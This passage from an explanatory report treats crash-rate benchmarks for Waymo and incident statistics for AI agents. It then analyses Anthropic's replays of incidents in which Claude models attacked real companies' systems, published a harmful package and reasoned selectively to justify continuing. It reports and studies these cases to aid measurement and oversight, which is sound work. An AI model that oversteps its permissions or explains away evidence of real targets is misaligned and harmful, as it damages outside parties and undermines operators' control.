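The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, carried out such a check. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed minor crashes from the automated vehicles' record instead of estimating how many human crashes went unreported. They reduced 1,692 federal reports to 977 separate incidents, then excluded those that were not true crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, which left 736. They read the description of each and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept the 22% for which they answered "yes" or "maybe", and including the "maybe" crashes counts against the automated vehicles.

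Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%).

These totals combine the cities in different proportions, so Simpson's paradox can arise. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes. At each city's human rate, human drivers would have had about 192 crashes over the Waymo mileage that the study's figures imply. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer. The study's figure is 68%, so the city mix makes little difference here.

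The benchmark itself makes a big difference, as the figures for injury crashes in San Francisco show.

| Source | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |

The two human benchmarks differ more than fivefold. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, since Waymo gives most weight to the districts where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. The benchmarks also cover different periods. Waymo has a large advantage under both methods, but for anyone who needs an exact figure, such as an insurer setting a premium, the choice of benchmark is a bigger source of uncertainty than chance.

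The study's methods were independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and companies wrote the crash descriptions. Teoh and colleagues say that the subjective coding of those often vague descriptions is perhaps the study's main limitation. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

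### Criticism and replies

Some critics object to the comparison with average human drivers, who include drunk and distracted people and drive many old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that such comparisons mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo has a fairly good answer, citing a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the human-driven cars explained very little of the gap. Emergency braking also mostly prevents rear-end collisions, while Waymo's rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% below the benchmark.

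The point about drunk and distracted drivers is harder to settle with data because nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo says the average driver is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on current road safety. Teoh and colleagues agree this is a legitimate question, but note that it differs from asking how well a human could drive, and that beating the average doesn't make a vehicle "safe".

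Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because fewer people can be hurt. In nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo had nobody inside. Of those crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of crashes with an occupied Waymo. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is convincing evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the reduction, although they probably explain some of the reduction in injuries.

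Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dashboards of totals can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae. He isn't objecting to the crash rates themselves, but even a perfectly adjusted crash rate would leave out a car that blocks a road without causing a crash.

### Why crash reports can't rank companies

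The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects federal crash reports from many companies. When it first released the data, it warned that it had not adjusted the counts for the number of vehicles or miles, and that they "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another". It also cautions that one crash may generate several reports, that some information may be unverified, and that a company's access to crash data affects what it reports. Infobae's count of 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal reports is hard to interpret for the same reasons.

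*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it doesn't need mileage and can include every company that files reports. However, a crash type's share can rise while its rate falls. In Waymo's own figures, front-to-rear collisions make up about 48% of its injury crashes and 17% of those in the human benchmark, yet Waymo has 48% fewer of them per mile. Their share is higher because Waymo's rates for other crash types are even further below the benchmark.

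Crash rates per mile can differ greatly between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco and found Waymo below the human benchmark and Cruise, then its competitor, well above it. This is better evidence about the systems than a national comparison would be, because both companies drove in the same city. But the data covered only about a million miles for Waymo and about three-quarters of a million for Cruise, and the two may have driven on different streets or at different hours.

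Tesla's comparisons are harder to assess. Its published crash rates include driving with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, so they measure the driver and the software together. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) examines changes Tesla made to its published rates. Even without those changes, the rates would need adjusting for road type, since drivers probably use such systems more on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile.

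Suppose assisted and unassisted driving were equally safe, each with 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on other roads. If motorways made up 90% of assisted miles and 30% of unassisted miles, their overall rates would be 0.65 and 1.55, and assisted driving would look 58% safer.

Detection also differs. NHTSA notes that many cars with driver assistance have limited ability to record a crash or send data to the manufacturer, so the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it.

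IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for improvements to the federal monitoring system. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report mileage monthly by location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised operation. No national rule requires this. Outsiders can calculate a crash rate for Waymo's whole driverless fleet largely because the company volunteers its mileage.

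### What agents would need in place of miles and road type

For agents, an operator would have to record the features of each run that play the part of mileage and road type.

| Feature | What to record | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | The type of work, and whether the agent could complete it within the rules | Labels such as "high-risk" that each operator defines for itself |
| Permissions | The access that the operator granted at the start, including write and internet access | Adjusting for access that the agent obtained during the run |
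| Safeguards | Which filters, approval steps and monitors were active | Assuming that a safeguard was on because it was on by default |
| Length of run | The time limit set in advance, and the time actually used | Adjusting only for time used, which partly depends on the agent |

The length of a run can be measured by the time used or by the time limit. Time used is a natural measure of exposure, like miles driven. But if one agent keeps trying for ten hours after another would have given up, and causes an incident in the ninth hour, comparing incidents per hour could hide the effect of its persistence. Comparing runs with the same time limit would include that effect.

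Recording all this would divide the runs into many small groups. Ten kinds of task, four levels of permission, three safeguard settings and three time limits make 360 combinations. If Anthropic's 141,006 test runs were spread evenly among them, each would contain about 390 runs, far too few to measure a rate of one in 23,500. Analysts would have to merge groups or predict the risk with a statistical model, and either method could introduce the same errors found in hospital comparisons. It would help to begin with the features likely to change the risk most, such as whether the agent has internet access and whether it can complete its task within the rules.

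Agents also lack an equivalent of the human benchmark. Police and road agencies have counted crashes and miles for decades, but few employers know how many times per thousand jobs their staff exceed their permissions. For now, it is more practical to compare agents with each other. If developers used shared definitions and published the number of runs and incidents in each group, customers could weight the rates by their own case mix. A customer whose work was 95% read-only would then expect incidents in 0.39% of runs with agent A and about 0.25% with agent B, instead of the 0.58% and 2.42% in the agents' overall records.

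## Do repeated incidents show a lasting trait of the system?

An agent that keeps having more incidents than others, even after adjustment for its tasks and permissions, may not be reckless. Researchers inferred a similar trait in factory workers a century ago, and the debate that followed showed that repeated accidents prove little by themselves.

According to *Accident Proneness* (Haight, 2001), the British government set up the Industrial Fatigue Research Board during the First World War because of the many deaths and injuries in war production. In a 1919 report for the board, Major Greenwood and Hilda Woods examined minor accidents among women in munitions factories and found that some had more accidents than chance would predict. *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (Greenwood and Yule, 1920) then worked out the theory, and one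 of its tables covers nearly 650 women who worked on six-inch shells for five weeks.

| Accidents | Women observed | Expected if all had the same risk | Expected if risks differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

The third column is the Poisson distribution. It predicts that about 8 women would have three or more accidents, but 26 did.

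For the last column, Greenwood and Yule assumed that each woman had her own accident rate, which stayed constant over the five weeks. Her count then follows a Poisson distribution around that rate. They also assumed that the rates varied between women according to a gamma distribution, a skewed curve in which most rates are low and a few are high. Together these assumptions produce the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is

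variance = *μ* + *μ*² ÷ *k*

Here *μ* is the average count and *k* is the shape of the gamma curve. When *k* is very large, everyone has nearly the same rate and the variance is close to *μ*, as in the Poisson distribution. The shell workers' counts had an average of 0.47 and a variance of 0.69, which gives a *k* of about 0.96. Under this model, the standard deviation of the women's underlying rates is *μ* ÷ √*k*, which is about as large as their average rate.

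Greenwood and Yule admitted choosing the gamma curve for convenience and said that any number of other skewed curves would do. But a few years later, Haight recounts, people began to call each woman's rate her "accident proneness". Cresswell and Froggatt (1962), in *Accident proneness, or variable accident tendency?*, observe that many people take the term to imply a greater chance of accidents in any environment. The shell workers' counts can't support that claim because they all come from one kind of work over one period.

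### Unequal from the start, or only after an accident?

Greenwood and Yule also recognised that everyone might instead start with the same risk, and that having an accident might change a person's risk of another. Statisticians call this contagion, even when no disease is involved. Haight credits Irwin with proving in 1941 that contagion can also produce the negative binomial. The result is often associated with the mathematician William Feller, and *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* describes Feller's 1943 paper as seminal.

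In the simplest version, a person who has had *y* accidents has a rate of

*a* + *b* × *y*

where *a* is everyone's starting rate and *b* is the amount that each accident adds. The counts then follow a negative binomial distribution with *k* = *a* ÷ *b*. If every shell worker had started with a rate of 0.38 accidents per five weeks, and each accident had added 0.40, the expected counts would be the same as in the last column of the table. The totals therefore can't tell us whether some women were more accident-prone from the start or whether a first accident doubled anyone's risk.

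Likewise, an operator with a list of incident totals for its agents cannot tell from the totals whether some agents were riskier from the beginning or whether an early incident left behind files or access that made later incidents more likely.

Haight uses the term "Great Percentage Fallacy" for a cruder argument, that some people must be accident-prone because a small share of people have most of the accidents. He cites an example that Moore published in 1956. Britain had about 6 million licensed drivers in 1952, and on average 25 of them had an injury accident each hour. Those 25 drivers had all of that hour's injury accidents, but this does not show that the other drivers were safe. Similarly, if 1,000 identical agents each had an expected count of 0.05 incidents, about 49 of them would usually have all the incidents by chance alone.

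### What a second period can show

If incidents reflect a lasting trait, individuals who have more of them in one period should tend to have more in the next. In *Practical Applications of the Statistics of Repeated Events, Particularly to Industrial Accidents*, Newbold (1927) reports that Greenwood and Woods found correlations of about 0.4 to 0.7 between workers' accident counts in two consecutive three-month periods. She made the same comparison in eleven groups of factory workers and found correlations of about 0.2 to 0.6 in nine groups and negligible ones in the other two.

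These correlations are stronger evidence of a lasting trait than they seem, because chance would keep them low even if each person's rate never changed. If rates follow a gamma distribution, the expected correlation between two equal periods is *μ* ÷ (*μ* + *k*), or about 0.33 for the shell workers. If agents averaged 0.01 incidents per period and *k* were 1, it would be only about 0.01. So when incidents are rare, a weak correlation between periods is poor evidence against a lasting trait.

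But a strong correlation doesn't rule out contagion, because under contagion people who had accidents in the first period would start the second with a higher risk. The next table gives predictions for another five weeks from the two models fitted to the shell workers, assuming that the effect of each accident is permanent.

| Accidents in the first five weeks | Expected in the next five, if risks always differed | Expected in the next five, if accidents are contagious |
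|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 1.92 |
| All women | 0.47 | 0.69 |

Both models predict that women with three accidents will go on to have about four times as many as women with none, but they make different predictions for the women with none. If risks always differed, a clean record suggests a below-average risk, so these women should have fewer accidents than the original average of 0.47. If accidents are contagious, a clean record leaves a woman's risk unchanged, so these women should still average 0.47. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* credits Bates and Neyman with showing that the two explanations can be distinguished only with individual histories, not with one set of totals.

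Comparing histories works only if we know that the general level of risk stayed the same. Every number in the last column is about 1.5 times the one beside it. If the work had become 1.5 times as dangerous in the second period, the records would show the pattern that contagion predicts, even without any contagion.

### Traits and constant hazards

A worker's accident rate could also stay high because her machine was more dangerous than her neighbour's. Newbold acknowledges that no statistical method can separate the personal part of a rate from a constant external hazard. For agents, this means that a system's record in one environment, however long, can't show how much of its incident rate is due to the system itself.

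Anthropic's four runs against a single company used the same model and the same scenario. The repetition shows that something about those runs was stable, but not whether it was the model or the scenario that produced the incidents.

Observing the same individuals in a different environment helps more. In four of Newbold's groups, the factory's ambulance room also treated injuries that workers suffered at home. Workers' home and factory accident counts correlated at 0.2 to 0.3, which suggests that workers carried some of the risk with them. However, a worker who sought treatment for every scratch would have had higher counts of both, so part of the correlation may come from differences in reporting.

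Later evidence was less favourable to the idea of accident proneness. Haight describes a 1952 study by Adelstein of men who shunted trains on the South African railways, covering 1,452 accidents over eleven years. Adelstein found no evidence of a correlation between injuries at work and at home. The men with the most accidents in their first year did not have a significantly different accident rate from the others over the next three years. He found signs of proneness in the men he could follow longest, but judged chance much more important.

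Haight guesses that accident proneness exists but that nobody can measure it, perhaps because clumsy people find ways to compensate. In *Bus accident record*, af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2009) found earlier investigations, or at least their conclusions, deficient, and tested whether bus drivers' liability to accidents is stable over time.

### How much does a bad record reveal?

Suppose an operator runs a fleet of different agents that averages 0.5 incidents per 1,000 runs, and one agent has three incidents in its first 1,000. The operator noticed this agent because its count was high, and high counts usually include some bad luck. So its count over the next 1,000 runs will probably be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean.

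We can estimate how much closer if we know how much the true rates vary across the fleet. Suppose they follow a gamma distribution with a shape of 1 and a rate parameter of 2, measured per 1,000 runs. The average is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, as required. To update this distribution with the agent's record, we add its incidents to the shape and its thousands of runs to the rate parameter:

estimated incident rate = (1 + 3) ÷ (2 + 1) = 1.33 per 1,000 runs

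This adjustment is called shrinkage because it pulls the raw rate of 3 towards the fleet average. It gives one-third of the weight to the agent's own record and two-thirds to the fleet average. The agent's record gets more weight as it grows.

| Agent's record | Raw rate per 1,000 runs | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 incidents in 1,000 runs | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 30 in 10,000 | 3 | 2.58 |
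| 300 in 100,000 | 3 | 2.95 |

On these assumptions, the agent with three incidents in 1,000 runs has a 93% chance of being worse than the fleet average. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 2.9 incidents per 1,000 runs, so the record is weak evidence that its rate is six times the average.

The estimate depends on how much we think incident rates vary across the fleet. If the shape were 10 and the rate parameter 20, the average would still be 0.5, but the agents' rates would be much more alike. The same record would then give an estimate of (10 + 3) ÷ (20 + 1), or 0.62. An operator can estimate the shape from the spread of counts across its fleet, using the variance formula above, but that estimate won't be reliable with only a handful of agents.

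Regression to the mean can also make a useless fix look effective. Suppose the operator gives the agent a stricter prompt after the three incidents, and the next 1,000 runs have only one. Even if the prompt did nothing, the expected count under the original assumptions was 1.33, and the chance of at most one incident was 63%. To find out whether the prompt helps, the operator could give it to a random half of the agents with bad records and compare them with the other half.

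### How agents differ from factory workers

The shell factory had many people doing similar work, whereas a popular agent is typically one system doing different work for many customers. Suppose 100 customers use identical copies of an agent, and their incident counts are more unequal than a Poisson distribution predicts. Because the copies share the same model weights (the numbers learned in training) and the same scaffold, the excess inequality must come from differences between the customers' environments or from contagion within them. The variance formula still applies, but *k* now describes the environments.

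Because copies of a model share weights, incidents from 100 copies can tell us a lot about that one system, but they count as only one example when an analyst estimates how much incident rates vary between models. Shared weights also make one copy's record a better guide to another copy's behavior than one worker's record is to a colleague's. If a copy oversteps when its task looks impossible, other copies will probably do so about as often in the same situation.

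New versions make long records less useful. Adelstein could follow some of his railwaymen for eleven years, but developers often replace a model within months. Suppose the agent with three incidents in 1,000 runs gets a new model and then has none in the next 1,000. If the operator treats the two versions as one system, the estimate falls from 1.33 to 4 ÷ 4 = 1 per 1,000 runs. If the operator discounts the old record, for instance by starting from a gamma distribution with the same average of 1.33 but a shape of only 1, the estimate falls to 0.57. The right discount depends on how much the new version changed the relevant behaviour, which the operator may not know.

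Misbehavior can also spread from one agent to another. In AISI's test, agents used material that an earlier agent had left behind. A series of such incidents may look like evidence of a lasting trait even if each later agent would have behaved well in a clean environment.

Unlike the factory researchers, an operator can restart the same agent with its memory cleared and its shared files and accounts reset. If the incident rate returns to its original level, the earlier incidents probably made later ones more likely. If the rate stays high, the cause lies in the system or in some part of the environment that the operator didn't reset.

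### Is honesty a trait?

Psychologists have debated a similar question about character. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. A child who cheated in one setting was only slightly more likely to cheat in another, with an average correlation between tests of about 0.2. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that such weak consistency was typical and that psychologists relied too much on broad traits.

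Small details of a situation can also seem to affect moral behaviour. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. It also notes that critics question whether some of the experiments are valid.

Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel that single actions are a poor measure of a trait, just as a single question is a poor test of mathematical ability. He found that people's behaviour was much more consistent when he averaged it over many days. A standard formula shows why. If two single tests have a correlation of *r*, and we average *n* comparable tests on each side, the correlation between the averages is

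*n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With an *r* of 0.2 and ten tests on each side, this is about 0.71.

Mischel and Epstein can both be right, because they were predicting different things. An insurer that covers thousands of an agent's runs mainly cares about the agent's average incident rate. An operator about to give the agent one dangerous job needs to know how it behaves in that situation, and a stable average may not help much.

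Some defenders of character traits respond by defining a trait as a profile of tendencies, one for each kind of situation. Bates and Neyman, in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, describe a similar assumption in accident research, where each person has a separate rate for each kind of accident under a given system of risks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Incident rate when the task looks solvable | 1% | 0.1% |
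| Incident rate when the task looks impossible | 1% | 9.1% |
| Overall rate if 10% of tasks look impossible | 1% | 1% |
| Overall rate if 50% of tasks look impossible | 1% | 4.6% |

Both agents have lasting dispositions, and they have the same incident rate on the first mix of tasks. But B is safer on ordinary tasks and much more dangerous on impossible ones, so an operator needs to know each agent's incident rate on each kind of task as well as its average.

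### Are language models consistent?

Recent studies of language models provide some evidence of consistency, although most measure personality, not incidents. In the most detailed, *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) studied an eight-billion-parameter model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. For each of five personality traits, they used 500 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair described the same situation, but one described a reaction typical of someone high in the trait and the other a reaction typical of someone low in it.

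They then looked for features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than for the other. The feature chosen for conscientiousness was active for 347 of the high-trait sentences and 31 of the low-trait ones. When they rewrote the sentences with different vocabulary and grammar, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature doesn't seem to depend on particular words.

Among the other traits, the gap between high-trait and low-trait sentences stayed about the same for agreeableness and fell slightly for extraversion. It fell from 274 to 151 for neuroticism and from 132 to 95 for openness, not far above the cut-off of 80. Some of this fall may be regression to the mean, since Zhang and colleagues had selected features partly for having a large gap on the original sentences.

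Strengthening or weakening these features also changed the model's answers in the expected direction across a separate set of situations. This is good evidence that the model has internal features related to personality, but weaker evidence that it has a stable personality of its own, because the same features can shift its behaviour in either direction.

*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) looked for consistency within similar situations, using four topics with 1,200 questions each. Questions on the same topic produced similar patterns in parts of the model linked to personality. But the paper displayed these patterns using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate the labelled groups, so some separation is expected. Questions on the same topic also share vocabulary. The result fits the idea of a situational profile, but the patterns may simply reflect the topic.

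Models' self-reports don't always match their behaviour, which is evidence against consistency. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) examined 18 models and, for 12 of them, tested whether self-reported traits predicted performance in behavioural tasks. It reports a dissociation between the two. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which giving a model a persona changed its self-reports but only weakly affected its behaviour in concrete situations. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on a questionnaire to find out whether an agent will stay within its limits.

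A model could describe itself badly and still act the same way every time, so this doesn't show that models' behaviour is inconsistent. Researchers have begun to test stability across contexts more directly, for instance with *PTCBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for personality traits. But a model with a perfectly stable score could still overstep its permissions in one environment and respect them in another. To measure a disposition to cause incidents, researchers would have to give the same system repeated opportunities to overstep, vary the wording and the setting, and count how often it did.

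## What do replays of a real incident show about its cause?

Replays measure how often a system oversteps in the same situation. The investigator cuts off the record of a run just before the act in question and has the model continue from there. Language models generate text partly at random, so the continuations differ. The investigator does this dozens of times and counts how often the act recurs, which gives a baseline rate.

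The investigator can then change one thing. Keeping the model and editing the record tests the evidence or instructions in front of the model:

effect of an edit = act rate from the edited record − act rate from the original record

Keeping the record and substituting another model tests the model:

effect of a model = other model's act rate − original model's act rate, both from the same record

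Suppose an agent oversteps in 60 of 100 replays, but in only 10 of 100 after the investigator adds a sentence forbidding the act. The sentence lowers the rate by 50 percentage points at the replayed point in the incident. If another model oversteps in 15 of 100 replays of the original record, changing the model lowers the rate by 45 points. Both effects can be large because the act may require both a vague prompt and a model that tends to overstep.

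Replays are especially useful when incidents are rare. At Anthropic's recorded rate of about one run in 23,500, a tester would need roughly 235,000 new runs to see ten more breaches, while a replay starts just before a breach. But replays can't show how often agents reach that point.

### Why Anthropic changed its judgement

The most detailed published replays are in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers the company's four incidents. In each, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target, and the prompt wrongly stated that the model had no internet access.

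| Model | What happened, in outline | Replayed? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Yes |
| Internal research model | Lost its target, then broke into an unrelated company's system | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's | Yes |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Could neither reach its target nor end the task, then broke into an outsider's machine | No |

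Anthropic's July diagnosis of an operational failure covered only the first three incidents. Anthropic based it partly on the models' written reasoning, which usually described the systems they reached as part of the exercise, and on the fact that the newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. By 31 August, Anthropic was describing both a security failure and two problems with the models, although it still thought the test set-up had contributed.

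In September Anthropic identified those problems as recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that Claude interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's own statements about them. Ezell and colleagues had cautioned a year earlier that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produces its actions. Replays avoid some of this difficulty because they measure what the model does under different conditions, whatever reasons it gives.

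### Opus 4.7 and permission

Opus 4.7 acknowledged in its reasoning that its target was a real company. Anthropic tested whether stronger evidence of this, or clearer evidence that nobody had authorised the attack, would have stopped it.

| Change to the record | Only read data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to get past access controls | Any action against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
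| Registration record showing a years-old business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system denying access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The exact percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition. If there were 48 and they were independent, the notice lowered the action rate by 46 points, with a 95% interval of about 28 to 64 points. The registration record lowered it by only 2 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 17, so a modest effect is still possible. With the operator's prohibition in place, zero actions in 48 replays would put the action rate below about 6%.

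The model's answers to questions help explain the difference. When Anthropic paused the record and asked whether the company was real, Opus 4.7 said yes 89% of the time. It said it had authorisation 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted it, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted. It raised the issue unprompted in only 1.5% of replays. Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have treated being able to reach the company's system as permission to attack it, and a clear refusal of permission usually corrected this.

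These intervals describe one part of one run. More replays would narrow them without showing whether Opus 4.7 respects such notices elsewhere.

### Mythos 5 and signs of a real target

Mythos 5 responded differently. Anthropic replayed two moments, first when the model was exploring its surroundings and then when it was about to commit to publishing the package. At the second moment, the model noted that its target might be real in about 11% of replays, and in about 88% when Anthropic added signs of a real system. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. At the first moment, it did so in 74% to 89% of replays, depending on the condition.

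Mythos 5 changed its behaviour only when Anthropic added a line saying bluntly that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. It then never published the package by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. This suggests that Mythos 5 was somewhat reluctant to harm real systems, but that very little doubt about whether they were real was enough to overcome that reluctance.

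An instruction also worked, but it worked best when it was recent. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last text in its context, 55% when it had taken one turn since then, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The round percentages would fit 20 replays per condition. If that is the number, the fall from 90% to 40% is too large to be chance, but the fall from 55% to 40% is a difference of only three replays and could be chance.

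Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity affects its behavior more than the instruction does. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents it replayed.

The replays don't test whether a clear limit in the original prompt would have prevented the incident, though Anthropic thought in July that it likely would have. An instruction at the start of the run would have been many turns old by the time Mythos 5 published anything, which suggests its effect would have been weak. But it would also have come before the model had a course of action to continue, so it might have kept the model from choosing the plan at all. To find out, Anthropic would have to run the whole task again with a different opening prompt.

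### Bias, or trust in a false prompt?

An agent can believe its operator's false statement about internet access without being biased. To test for bias, Anthropic took each result that Mythos 5 had received from its tools and showed it, with nothing else, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described about 1% of them that way, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the other 27%.

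This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies directly, so they could not ignore the question, but leaving out the 27% raises the original figure only to about 1.5%. The copies also hadn't seen the prompt, which said there was no internet access, and someone who had read that could reasonably need more convincing.

Even so, repeated evidence should eventually overcome that initial doubt. Suppose an agent that has read the prompt puts the odds that it is on the real internet at 1 to 99, and each new sign is twice as likely there as in a simulation. After ten independent signs, the odds are 1,024 to 99, or a probability of about 91%.

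Mythos 5's answers moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was near zero by around its 1,400th, when it published the package. This is the best evidence that trust in the prompt doesn't fully explain its behaviour.

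The scaffold may also have contributed. During the run, it twice replaced older text with a summary to save space. The share of answers acknowledging real effects fell to near zero after the first summary and rose to about 40% after the second. Anthropic doesn't explain these changes, but they suggest that what the scaffold keeps from earlier in a run can affect how the model describes its situation.

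It is harder to establish whether Mythos 5 knew its actions might cause harm. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the exchange as a private note, and 13% otherwise. When it acknowledged possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took the acknowledgment back 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity found possible signs of unspoken doubt in 44 of 234 places where the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. Those tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive.

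An operator can use the other results without resolving this question, because a model that ignores evidence is dangerous near real systems whether or not it does so knowingly.

### Would the research model have stopped again?

The research model's decision to stop was one of Anthropic's reasons for optimism in July. In September, Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model had recognised a real company. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

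The model might still have stopped eventually. If it had a 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, independently of what came before, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945^10, or about 43%. If its decisions were closely linked, a model that carried on once might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic isn't sure which case is closer to the truth.

The 5.5% may also be too low. In replays lasting several turns, another Claude model generated the results of the agent's tool calls. If some of those results looked artificial, the agent had a new reason to believe it was in a simulation.

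Editing the record showed what the model's decision to stop depended on. The model never stopped when a fictitious company name replaced the real one. Anthropic also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning for it. The model stopped in every replay when the opening stated that the target was real, and in none when it stated that the situation was a simulation. With a neutral opening, the model stopped in 14% of replays, which is the right baseline for these two results because inserting any text might affect the model.

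The most useful edit for an operator was telling the model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. In the original incident, the test environment had automatically shut down the research model's target after 24 hours. When Anthropic added the new instruction and replayed the incident from around the shutdown, the model gave up within four turns every time. From a later point, when it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of replays. The edit both allowed the model to stop and promised no penalty, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

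The early version of Opus 4.6 provides some evidence that being able to end a task matters. It accidentally made its own target unreachable, identified the task as impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. A working command would presumably have ended the run before the breach.

### Nine models at the same moments

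Anthropic also tested different models on the same records. It gave nine Claude models the records of three of the incidents up to just before the harmful acts, and counted how often each model stopped on its next turn. The table gives approximate figures for some of the models.

| Model | Mythos 5's record | Research model's record | Opus 4.7's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that produced the record | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
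| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 25% | 48% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Anthropic concludes that its two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, generally behaved better than older models. The evidence is good for Mythos 5.1 but mixed for Opus 5, which stood down in every replay of Mythos 5's record and almost none of the research model's. With the three moments weighted equally, Opus 5 stood down in about half of its replays, roughly the same as the older Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5.1 did so in about 80%. An investigator with only Mythos 5's record would have judged Opus 5 safer than Mythos 5.1, but one with only the research model's record would have judged it much less safe.

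A model that stands down once may still cause an incident at a later opportunity. If it proceeds 15% of the time, it has a 56% chance of proceeding at least once in five independent opportunities. The replays also gave each model a history of another model's actions. A model might continue a plan that it would not have started itself, or it might notice a problem more easily because the plan was not its own.

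Replaying a real incident makes the model that caused it look worse than other models, because investigators chose the situation based on that model's failure. Suppose models A and B each overstep half the time in 2 of 100 situations and never in the other 98, but their two bad situations are different. Each model has an overall rate of 1%. If A causes an incident, it must have happened in one of A's bad situations, so replays from that moment will show a rate of 50% for A and 0% for B. Investigators could discover the mistake by also replaying incidents that B caused.

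The replay of AISI's incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked far more often than three other models, has this problem because it began at a moment when Mythos 5 had already gone wrong. Counting whole runs avoids the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs of AISI's challenge, or 21%. AISI found 10 such runs out of 122 in total, so there was only one among the other 79, or about 1.3%. The runs weren't fully independent, but the gap makes it unlikely that Mythos 5's poor replay results come only from the choice of moment.

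### Starting again in a simulation

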